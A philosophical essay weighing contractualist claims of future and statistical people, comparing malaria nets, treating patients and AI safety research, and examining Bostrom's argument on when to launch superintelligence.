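A victim does not lose their claim just because nobody can identify them. Parfit compares the glass to an arrow that someone shoots into a distant wood, where it wounds a stranger. The archer could not have identified the stranger, but that is no excuse if he should have known that somebody might be there. Not knowing who the stranger is does not make the wound any less serious. Parfit thinks distance in time is equally irrelevant. If we discounted future deaths by 5 per cent a year, one death next year would count for more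 than a billion deaths in 500 years.

In real life the two kinds of victim can be hard to tell apart. Stopping to bury some glass might make someone late home and change who is alive a century later. Parfit would ignore effects like this because nobody can predict them, but we can't ignore them when the policy is large. He imagines a community that buries nuclear waste. The waste stays safe for centuries, until an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40. The policy has also changed who is born, so none of the victims would have existed without it.

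*Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh 2020) defends an account on which we can harm people by causally contributing to their bad condition, even if they would not have been better off otherwise. On an account like this, burying the waste may well have harmed the people whom the radiation kills, and so given them a complaint. Parfit worries that they would not regret the decision, since they are glad to have lived. Still, they suffer something that whoever buried the waste helped to cause, which is not true of people who never exist.

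### Almost certain never to exist

In the Rethink Priorities essay that compares Amy with 200 others, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author give a different reason for thinking that future people have weak claims. They grant for the sake of argument that merely possible people can have claims, then ask how likely any one of them is to be born. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so a single couple has about 700,000 trillion possible pairings of sperm and egg.

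Suppose that a life is worth 100 units and that some act guarantees that this couple will have one child instead of none. If every pairing is equally likely, each possible child has a claim of 100 divided by 700,000 trillion, which is less than a quadrillionth of a unit. Amy's claim was 50. The possible grandchildren have even weaker claims, since it is also uncertain who their parents will be. If the act only lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, we have to divide by 10,000 again. On the ex ante view we cannot add these claims together, so it doesn't help that there are so many of them. (Emma Curran also argues for helping people now, but her argument does not depend on non-identity.)

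The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to far more people than Fischer needs. The child in the wood will exist whatever we do about the glass, but before she is conceived, the chance that this particular child will exist is just as small. The same is true of every child in Parfit's two programmes. If we leave the parents' interests aside, an ex ante contractualist who reasons this way should cure one living person's headache before saving 1,000 children a year from a disability. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that we have described the children wrongly.

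Suppose we owe a justification to whoever is alive then, rather than to each particular person who might be. If there is a 50 per cent chance that some child will step on the glass, whoever steps on it has a claim with half the weight of a claim against certain injury, however unlikely it was that she in particular would be born. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* reading, which is about whoever fits a description, as opposed to a *de re* reading, which is about a particular individual.

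Fischer and a co-author reject the de dicto reading. They say contractualism is attractive because it explains why we care about morality, which is that we want to be able to justify ourselves to others, and that most people don't care about justifying themselves to whoever might live in the far future. This may be true of people who will live in 10,000 years, but it is much less plausible for the next few generations. A couple may save money for a grandchild who hasn't been conceived yet, and they aren't saving it for a particular one of the 700,000 trillion possible pairings. If our concerns settle how we should describe future people, they seem to favour the description "whoever our grandchild turns out to be".

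Parfit has a better objection to using descriptions. A general can always make his side the winning side, either by winning battles or by changing sides when he is about to lose. Likewise, "her child" can be better off because a particular child has a better life or because she has a different child. Hare accepts this and thinks we should sometimes ask how life would have gone for whoever would have taken a person's place, even if that replacement never exists. This reasoning supports Parfit's verdict on preconception testing, but it no longer gives any particular person a complaint.

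So the description "whoever is alive then" escapes the argument from improbability if somebody will be alive then. It protects the child in the wood, and it lets us ask whether the radiation victims got a worse life than whoever would have lived in their place. But it can't give a claim to people who never live because humanity has died out. If AI kills everyone in 2100, nobody fits the description "whoever is alive in 2200", so we have no life to compare with a better one.

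### Who is wronged by extinction?

If an AI kills everyone on Earth, it plainly does something terrible to the people it kills. People disagree about whether there is anything else to regret. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts the possible answers into three groups. Torres doubts that superintelligence will cause extinction, but uses the scenario to compare these answers.

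| View | AI kills everyone violently | AI persuades everyone not to have children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further loss | Very bad, because of the deaths and because of what the end of humanity prevents | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist (most versions) | A very bad way to die out, though the world is better afterwards | Very good |

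On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and deaths it involves. A disaster that kills all 8 billion people is worse than one that kills 99 per cent of them only by the additional 80 million deaths. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications, but thinks those deaths would be unimaginably terrible. People who knew that everyone was dying might also suffer in a way that the victims of an ordinary disaster do not, since they could take no comfort in the world going on without them. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Torres quotes, reaches a similar answer from contractualism. She argues that if extinction did nothing to current people against their will, it would not be wrong, because nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it.

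On a further-loss view, which Parfit held, the last 80 million deaths matter far more than the 80 million before them, because they also end humanity's future. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a stable population, about 500 trillion more people could live, or 62,500 for every person alive today. Other further-loss theorists care more about art, science or unfinished projects than about the number of lives.

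A further-loss theorist doesn't have to say that extinction wrongs those 500 trillion people. *Against Person Affecting Views (2009)* argues that there are no unborn individuals waiting to be deprived of life, so the loss must be a loss to the world as a whole. We can then call extinction a tragedy without inventing victims. But it is unclear how a world can lose anything when nobody is left in it, and the view doesn't help a contractualist, who needs a person to complain. If the view is right, the missing generations give us a reason to prevent extinction, but we don't owe it to them to do so.

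I would therefore expect most contractualists to say that extinction wrongs the people it kills and nobody else.

That group extends beyond the people alive today. If the catastrophe came thirty years from now, almost everyone under thirty whom it killed would be someone not yet conceived. On the de re reading, none of them has more than a negligible claim on us now, whereas on the de dicto reading each has the same claim as anyone else alive when it happens, because each will have a life to lose.

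## Ten patients or AI safety research

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues for helping people now without relying on how unlikely any particular person is to be born. She assumes that future people will have the same kind of claims as people alive today, but argues that most future people's claims will be extremely weak. She opposes *longtermism*, the view that we should give great weight to improving the very far future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend it, conservatively estimate that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. If so, even a minute improvement in each person's prospects has an enormous expected benefit. Curran grants this, but denies that it creates an obligation, because such an obligation would depend on adding people's claims together.

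Her example is a philanthropist called Arthur. He can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly live with it, or he can give the money to AI security research. Each person in a country of 100 million has a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe during their lifetime, and his donation would halve that risk.

The donation to research would reduce expected deaths in the country from 100 to 50, saving 40 more lives in expectation than treating the patients would. But it would improve each inhabitant's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million. If a life is worth 100 units, each patient has a claim of almost 100 and each inhabitant has a claim of 0.00005. Everyone in the example is already alive, although Curran means it as a model for choices about people in the distant future.

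### Four ways to weigh the claims

On the ex ante view without aggregation, Arthur must treat the patients, because he compares claims one at a time and each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as any inhabitant's.

Partial aggregation might favour the research, but only if the inhabitants' claims are relevant to the patients'. Curran tests for relevance by adapting an idea from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. We are each allowed to care more about our own life than about a stranger's, but only up to a point. For example, you may let a stranger die to avoid dying yourself, but not to avoid a sore throat. On Curran's *sacrifice test*, your claim to avoid a harm is relevant to another person's claim only if you would be allowed to let them suffer their harm to avoid suffering yours.

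Curran applies the test to Harry, who sees a child choking on a sweet across the road when nobody else is around to help. He can't see any traffic, but visibility is poor and there is a very small chance that a vehicle will kill him as he crosses. Most people would say he has to cross. So a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a large one, and the inhabitants' claims count for no more against the patients' than headaches would. Some people have told Curran that they feel differently about an abstract version in which the rescuer has to enter a low-risk death lottery. She isn't sure she does, and would in any case give more weight to what people think about everyday risks.

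The test is flawed because it considers one rescuer at a time. Suppose, in a larger version of Hope's rescue party, that saving ten children required 100 million people to cross roads like Harry's, each facing an independent 1 in 2 million risk of death. Any one of them might have a duty to cross if that were enough to save a child, but if they all crossed, about 50 would die.

Curran has another reason for ignoring the inhabitants' claims on the ex ante view. Nobody will experience the sum of 100 million tiny improvements in people's prospects, just as nobody experiences the sum of many passengers' delays when a train stops to avoid killing a man on the track. This argument is weaker on the ex post view, where each person who dies loses their whole life.

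If the inhabitants' risks were independent, Curran agrees that an ex post theorist should fund the research. About 100 people would die without it and about 50 with it, so Arthur could tell the ten patients that many more people would have died if he had treated them instead. But AI would kill either everyone in this country or nobody, so no possible outcome has 50 deaths. His donation has a 99.99995 per cent chance of saving nobody and a 1 in 2 million chance of saving all 100 million. Each inhabitant still has a complaint about death, but Arthur has to discount it by 99.99995 per cent.

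| How Arthur weighs claims | If the risks are independent | If everyone lives or dies together |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, no aggregation | Treat the patients | Treat the patients |
| Ex ante, partial aggregation | Treat the patients | Treat the patients |
| Ex post, no aggregation | Fund the research | Treat the patients |
| Ex post, partial aggregation | Fund the research | Treat the patients |
| Full aggregation | Fund the research | Fund the research |

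The fourth row depends again on the sacrifice test, and on what Arthur could say to the patients. He can't tell them that he expects other people to die if he treats them, because he is almost certain that nobody will die. Curran thinks expected deaths have no moral importance in themselves. They are useful when they roughly match what will happen, as they do with independent risks, but they don't match it in this case.

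This explains the difference between the columns, but it has the same uncomfortable consequence as in the case of the gas that might kill all of California. On this account, if a danger could destroy a whole country at once, every potential victim's claim is weaker, though many people think that possibility makes the danger worse.

### High starting risks and a plane over an island

One objection is that Arthur's country starts out unusually safe, whereas some of the dangers that worry longtermists may be quite likely. Curran replies that the claims are weak because we have so little control over the far future that we can reduce the risk by only a tiny amount, whatever its original size. She allows two exceptions. Some measures, such as leaving money in trust, might be very likely to help future people. And if future people are likely to be very badly off, we might have reason to give extra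 weight to even small improvements in their prospects.

Her reply is correct for a single donation. Cutting a 50 per cent risk to 49.99995 per cent lowers each person's risk by 1 in 2 million, as Arthur's donation does. But the original risk also limits how much any number of donations can achieve. Even if research made Arthur's country completely safe, each inhabitant's risk would fall by only 1 in a million. If the risk were 10 per cent, research could remove up to 100,000 times as much. Our poor control over the far future is also a weak reason to think we can do little about a catastrophe that may happen in the next twenty years.

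The second objection, which Curran credits to Kacper Kowalczyk, concerns the order of her steps. She first discounts each inhabitant's claim for improbability, then asks whether the discounted claim is relevant to the patients' claims. If we judged relevance by what people stand to lose and discounted afterwards, as Francis does, the inhabitants' claims would add up to 50 lives and outweigh those of the ten patients.

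Curran answers with the example of a new flight path that would make many journeys much shorter but would pass over a remote island where one person lives. There is a tiny chance that a plane will fall on the islander. If we judge relevance before discounting, convenience is never relevant to death, so we may not open the flight path no matter how small the risk.

Curran's example defeats a rule based only on what each person might lose. We could instead let a claim count if either the possible loss or the discounted claim is comparable with the claim on the other side. Then the passengers' convenience could count against a minute risk to the islander, and the inhabitants' small risks of death could count against the patients' near-certain deaths. This rule would have a problem like that of the merged hospital wards. Convenience could outweigh a tiny risk of death, and many tiny risks could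 outweigh a certain death, but convenience could never outweigh a certain death. Partial aggregation already has that kind of problem, though, so Curran's reply does not rule out this version of the objection.

### A volcano above a city

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers whether her reasoning has implausible implications. A volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in the city below. An expensive engineering project would remove the danger, but the money could instead cure Donald, a patient in another city who will otherwise die. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation. Since the volcano will kill everyone or nobody, contractualism seems to require the government to cure Donald on both the ex ante and the ex post views. Curran calls this a hard bullet to bite and explores two ways to avoid it.

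Curran first suggests judging a whole programme of disaster prevention instead of each project. For example, if each of 45 flood barriers has an independent 5 per cent chance of saving a town, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one will. The government can then reasonably expect the programme to save lives, even though it can't expect this of any one barrier. She doubts that this reasoning could support work on the usual longtermist catastrophes, because each project changes the odds so little that nobody could fund enough of them.

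She points out two problems with this solution. First, a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving a town seems well worth having, but each resident's complaint is still weaker than that of a patient who is certain to die. To justify the programme, a contractualist would have to accept partial aggregation. Second, a useless project could become permissible just by being part of a successful programme.

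Second, she suggests considering why the chance of saving anyone is low. Engineers may know that a building design works and be unsure only whether there will be an earthquake. The longer the building stands, the more likely the design is to save someone. If the volcano had a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting in any given year, a permanent defence would have about a 39 per cent chance of saving the city at some point in 1,000 years. By contrast, we don't know whether attempts to shape the far future work at all, and waiting longer doesn't make them more likely to succeed.

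AI safety research could fall on either side of this distinction. If a method would reliably stop a dangerous system, the main uncertainty is whether such a system will appear, and the method resembles an earthquake-proof building. If nobody knows whether the method would work on a system more capable than the ones researchers tested it on, it is more like the far-future projects Curran has in mind. We can't determine by philosophical argument which description fits a particular piece of research.

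One clear attraction of Curran's view is that it gives us a principled reason to refuse Pascal's mugger, a character in a thought experiment who asks for your wallet in exchange for an astronomically large reward that you will almost certainly never receive. Someone who maximises expected value seems to have to hand it over, but an ex post contractualist can refuse because each person who might benefit has a negligible claim.

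But Curran admits that the argument may count against the theories she starts from. Anyone who is sure that governments may protect people from natural disasters or catastrophic risks could conclude that the restrictions on adding up claims are wrong. She still thinks that we must stop the train for the man on the track and that working on catastrophic risks must at least be permissible, but she concludes that "there might not be a moral theory that can consistently do both".

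### From Amy to malaria nets

Fischer's essay for Rethink Priorities argues for a similar conclusion from the ex ante view. Its first two steps extend Jones's priority over the World Cup viewers to Amy's priority over 200 people who each face a much smaller risk. The third applies the same rule to charity. Money for malaria nets gives some people a substantially better chance of survival, whereas money for preventing human extinction gives a great many people a very slightly better chance.

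The third step depends on the numbers. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that an asteroid has a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction, and adds that people commonly assume a project might reduce extinction risk by "one basis point", or 1/10,000. If this means 1/10,000 of the existing risk, work on asteroids gives each person a 1 in 10 billion chance of being saved. For a 10 per cent risk from AI, the chance would be 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000 if the risk fell by 0.01 percentage points.

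Fischer and his co-author concede that work on AI risk "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism" if AI is dangerous enough to people already alive and we can reduce the danger by enough. They doubt that most people should believe both claims, and note that many estimates of the chance of extinction from AI in the next several decades are very low. Fischer later told readers that he was pessimistic about our ability to reduce the risk.

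They make a similar concession about fates worse than death. If we must choose between cutting one person's risk of fifty years of torture from 0.0002 to 0.0001 and cutting another's risk of death from 0.2 to 0.1, the first person may have the stronger claim. But they think a malicious AI able to inflict such torture is so improbable that this will rarely matter.

Several readers replied that contractualism wouldn't favor funding malaria nets either. One imagined that Mary is almost certain to die of a rare disease that would cost $1 billion to cure. Every American could pay for the cure by giving up about $3, and nobody's complaint about losing $3 would be nearly as strong as hers. The reader added that a net costs about the same but gives each recipient only a small chance of avoiding death. A strict ex ante contractualist should therefore cure Mary before buying hundreds of millions of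 nets.

Another reader noticed that the theory can make it wrong to look for better charities. Suppose a charity is certain to help Ana but could also investigate Ben and Carla, after which it would be equally likely to help any of the three. Investigating both lowers Ana's chance by 67 percentage points and raises the others' by only 33 each, so she has the strongest complaint. But the charity could add Ben first, which lowers Ana's chance by 50 points and raises his by 50, and then add Carla, which lowers Ana's and Ben's chances by 17 points each and raises hers by 33. The theory permits each of these steps but forbids going straight to the same result.

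Fischer replied that every moral theory has horrible implications. He was arguing only that anyone who gives contractualism some credence should hesitate to spend everything on preventing extinction, not that contractualism is true. That is a reasonable defence of the essay, but it doesn't answer the objection about Mary. Malaria nets come out best in the essay partly because its options don't include helping a patient like Mary or Arthur's ten patients.

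### What one child gains from a net

It is easier to estimate how much a malaria net helps one child than how much AI safety research helps anyone. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes the charity evaluator's largest grant to date, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell estimates that without nets, malaria would kill 0.88 per cent of children under five there each year. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that a net reduces a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24 to 56 per cent, depending on location, for each year of effective protection. Multiplying these figures gives an annual reduction of 0.21 to 0.49 percentage points in the child's risk of death, or between 1 in 470 and 1 in 200.

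Some direct evidence suggests that the nets save lives in Congo. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* reports an analysis of rural areas with a lot of malaria, where mortality before age five was 1.3 percentage points lower among children born in the year after a net campaign. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so chance could explain this result. Using its own model, GiveWell predicts that malaria deaths will fall by 28 per cent in the first year, which would reduce each child's risk of dying from malaria by about 1 in 400.

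A child who gets a net is usually at risk of malaria rather than already suffering from it, just as Arthur's compatriots are at risk from AI, and if she survives nobody will know whether the net saved her. GiveWell expects its grant to pay for about 46 million nets that nobody would otherwise have distributed and to avert the deaths of 67,000 children, all of them statistical victims. That is one death averted for nearly every 700 extra nets. Anyone who gives priority to people who are already suffering should prefer treating children who have malaria now to distributing nets.

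Small donations are another problem for the ex ante argument. Rethink Priorities says that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is like choosing people at random from a large population to receive nets. Suppose someone gives $6,000, which buys about 1,000 extra nets at GiveWell's estimate of $6 each, and any of 10 million children might receive one. Each child then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a net that lowers their risk of death by at most 1 in 200. The donation therefore improves each child's prospects by no more than 1 in 2 million, the same amount by which Arthur's donation to AI research improves the prospects of each of his compatriots.

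The case for the nets is far stronger on the ex post view. If the risks are roughly independent and 700 nets avert one death on average, 1,000 nets have about a three in four chance of saving at least one child. So Curran's point about correlated risk supports small donations to malaria nets better than the ex ante view that Fischer and the co-author rely on. The ex ante view gives each child a strong claim only if we can say in advance which children will get the nets.

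### The same case for eight billion living people

Suppose a programme would reduce everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent. Each of the 8 billion people alive today gains 1 chance in 10,000, which adds up to 800,000 expected lives. This calculation doesn't depend on people who may never be born. If a child in Congo is sure to get a net, she gains about 25 times as much as any one of those 8 billion people. Each of Arthur's ten patients gains nearly 10,000 times as much as any one of them.

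The answer changes with both the original risk and the share of it that we can remove:

| Risk of dying in an AI catastrophe | Gain per person if we remove 1/1,000 of the risk | If we remove 1/100 | If we remove 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
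| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Someone who adds up every claim should treat the ten patients in the top-left case, where the programme saves only eight lives in expectation worldwide, and choose the programme in every other case in the table. Someone who compares claims one at a time would prefer a net that gives a child a gain of 1 in 400 to the programme, except in the last two cells of the right-hand column. There, each living person gains more from the AI programme than a child gains from a net, which is the reversal that Fischer and the co-author concede. In every cell, each person gains far less from the programme than each of the ten patients gains from treatment.

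The higher rows of risk are not far-fetched, whatever weight such estimates deserve. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites Ord's 2020 estimate of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over the next century and Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of more than 10 per cent by 2070. In a 2022 survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. As a group, the researchers also gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. AI has since advanced faster than almost anyone expected, so the survey's figures are better used as illustrations than as current odds.

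We also can't read these estimates as a living person's risk of death. Some of them include disempowerment, which people might survive, and many people alive today will have died of something else before the century ends. If Ord's 10 per cent is spread evenly over ten decades, the risk in any one decade is about 1 per cent. If most of the risk comes soon, more of the 10 per cent applies to people alive now.

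Harry's case can help us decide which of these gains are relevant to a certain death. Road accidents kill about 41,000 Americans a year, or roughly 1 in 8,000. If crossing the road to save the child carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, it would be slightly less dangerous than a typical year on American roads, and many people would still expect Harry to do it. If the risk were 1 in 100, he could reasonably refuse. A programme that removed a tenth of a 10 per cent risk would give each person a 1 in 100 chance of being saved, so on Curran's own test their claims would count against the patients' claims and easily outweigh them. She could still object that the programme has a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody.

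It also matters whether we are judging one donation or a whole programme. As one reader of Fischer's essay pointed out, $100,000 can buy nets that give some children a large benefit, but would pay for only a year or so of work by one or two AI researchers. Spending 1,000 times as much on nets would mostly help more children, without helping any one child much more, while the same increase for AI safety could raise the benefit to every living person. A contractualist may therefore have to tell each donor to buy nets, but tell all of them together to fund AI safety.

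### What cost-benefit analysis already supports

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They think the usual longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which voters would never accept. So they use the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to transport and pollution.

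They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI and pandemics with his estimate for full-scale nuclear war gives a risk of about 17 per cent over a century, or 1.85 per cent in a decade if the risk is constant. After allowing for people who would survive the catastrophe or die of something else first, they put the average American's risk of dying in one at about 1 per cent over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

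They propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, early detection of new diseases, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans then works out as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
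- Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million for each statistical life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.

About 80 per cent of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the measures would be worth their cost even if we ignored everyone else. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. If we assume that reduction, value a life at the department's main figure of $11.8 million and use a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

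The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weakest number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our evidence about our own. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The result also applies to the whole set of measures, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the same assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1.5 in 100,000.

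Their argument answers the objection that longtermism sacrifices the living to people who may never exist. It doesn't answer Curran's objection, because it relies on the value of a statistical life, which adds up what many people would pay to avoid small risks. But someone who rejects that method would also have to reject the usual case for crash barriers and clean air rules, which give each person a similarly small benefit.

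These measures can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best way for a donor to save lives. If they lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they save about 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. GiveWell's grant for nets averts a death for about $4,100. If $10 billion of AI safety work lowered the risk by 0.01 points on its own, it would cost $20,000 per expected life saved, about five times as much as the nets. At 0.1 points, it would cost $2,000, about half as much as the nets.

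## People dying now and the case against delaying advanced AI

Arthur's ten patients compete with AI safety research for his money. But other patients may have an interest in AI arriving quickly, because a sufficiently capable system might cure them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), uses this possibility to argue against long delays. His earlier paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence might cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, but it might also kill everyone.

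Some writers compare building advanced AI to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks they forget that everyone alive is going to die anyway, and he compares it instead to risky heart surgery for a patient whose disease will otherwise be fatal. He considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. People usually cite concern for the living as a reason to pay less attention to AI catastrophe, but Bostrom uses it to argue for accepting a higher risk of one.

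### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average living person has 40 years left. This is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. He supposes that if the launch of superintelligence goes well, everyone will permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

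Suppose launching now has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

At a risk of 97 per cent, a person can expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, still two more than without AI.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI cured some diseases but left ageing alone, and people had 60 years left instead of 40, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. If those years were also twice as good, it would be 67 per cent. Bostrom calls 1,400 conservative because AI might also prevent accidents and infections, though he told one reader that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily as an illustration. When he repeated the figure in a podcast interview in November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human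 Lifespans* pointed out that he had no clinical evidence that people could live so long.

### How long to wait

In practice, advanced AI can be launched later, rather than today or never. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, 1 person in 40 dies each year before the launch, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

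Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Delaying the launch by a year at the start removes about 5 percentage points of risk. In that year 2.5 per cent of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so these deaths lower expected survival by only about 1.25 points, and waiting is worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and more of the people who die waiting would have survived the launch. The two effects balance when the risk reaches about 19 per cent, after 9.4 years. By then about a fifth of the people who were alive at the start have died.

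Very slow progress in reducing the risk shortens the best delay because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress shortens it because the work is soon done. With the same starting risk, the best delay is 3.9 years if the risk halves every year and zero if it falls by only 1 per cent a year.

Bostrom then changes what the model values. The table gives the best delay as he adds each assumption to the ones above it.

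| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Later years count for 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
| Extra years matter less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

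Discounting favours delay because the centuries that AI might add are mostly far away, while an early death takes away years that still count almost fully. Better lives after the launch favour launching sooner. The last row accounts for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. The two right-hand columns start from roughly the risk that the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks we face in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

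The launch date in Bostrom's basic model is probably too early, even on his own terms. The model's death rate of 1 in 40 a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among the world's 8 billion people, but the actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or about 0.8 per cent of the population. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but the model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people die when they are old. At today's death rate, the same reasoning implies waiting until the risk falls to about 6 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes about 11 years rather than 8 months. The people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, but still much longer than 8 months.

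Bostrom also expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the dangerous system itself and can test it before releasing it widely. In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and the risk is now 50 per cent. The risk falls by 5 per cent a year until the system exists, then very quickly for a few months, then more slowly again. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system is ready. If developers could also hurry, they should skip the five years entirely and still pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Skipping the five years brings the launch forward by that much, but on the scenario's figures it raises the risk at launch from about 20 to about 26 per cent.

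He does not present this as a policy recommendation. Nobody controls the date, and he lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire, such as coming too early to be useful or driving the work into secret military programmes.

### Who is worse off?

Some people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this should shorten the wait before launching advanced AI, though he does not calculate by how much. Sick, old and poor people have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and those close to death cannot wait for better odds.

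This assumes that being badly off means having few years left. If it instead means having lived few years so far, the young are worse off, and they benefit from waiting. Bostrom rejects this second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived fewer years.

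That seems right, but both people in the example would otherwise die at the same age. If AI kills a child of ten, the child has had far less life than a patient who dies at 80 waiting for a cure. So the example doesn't answer a serious complaint that the young have about an early launch.

Bostrom also considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about 70 years. On this view, an old person gains little from a cure and a child could lose a great deal, so the best delay is much longer. Bostrom suspects that people find the view attractive because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness, which AI might remove. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

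### An actual victim and a merely possible cure

A woman with terminal cancer is suffering now, and her doctors know who she is. If actual sufferers come first, that is a weaker reason to hurry advanced AI for her sake than it may seem, because the benefit to her is uncertain even though her illness is not. For AI to save her, the launch must not kill everyone, the AI must find a cure, and the cure must reach her before she dies. Arthur could promise his ten patients a treatment that almost certainly works, but nobody can promise her one.

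The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but people can still wait years for a treatment that already exists, as happened with HIV drugs.

Most of the people whom a delay would kill are not dying now. The 170,000 people who die today will die whatever anyone decides about AI. Suppose cures would have arrived in 2035 and a pause postpones them to 2036. The pause would lead to about 60 million deaths in that extra year. Many of those people feel well now, and nobody can say who they are. They are statistical victims, as are the people whom safety research would save. Their deaths still count, and there are a great many of them if the cures would really have come.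 But the case for a faster launch to save them does not rest on the priority of actual sufferers.

### A dying patient, an 80-year-old and a child

Some people who are dying now might still benefit from an immediate launch, and we can compare their claims with other people's. Suppose launching carries a 50 per cent risk today, and that this risk would fall by a tenth of its value each year, to about 17 per cent after ten years. A successful launch gives everyone alive at the time another 1,400 years. Consider three people. The first is a patient with one year left. The second is an 80-year-old who has nine years left on average and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the next ten. The third is a ten-year-old child who is almost certain to survive the next ten years.

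| Person | Expected years if AI launches now | Expected years if it launches in ten years | Ex ante claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying patient | 700 | 1 | 699 for launching now |
| 80-year-old | 700 | 469 | 231 for launching now |
| Child | 700 | 1,166 | 466 for waiting |

All three would be better off with a launch today than with no launch ever, since even the child can expect only 70 more years without one, but they disagree about the date. A contractualist who compares ex ante claims one at a time must side with the patient and favour launching now, although this exposes every child in the world to a 50 per cent risk of death instead of 17 per cent.

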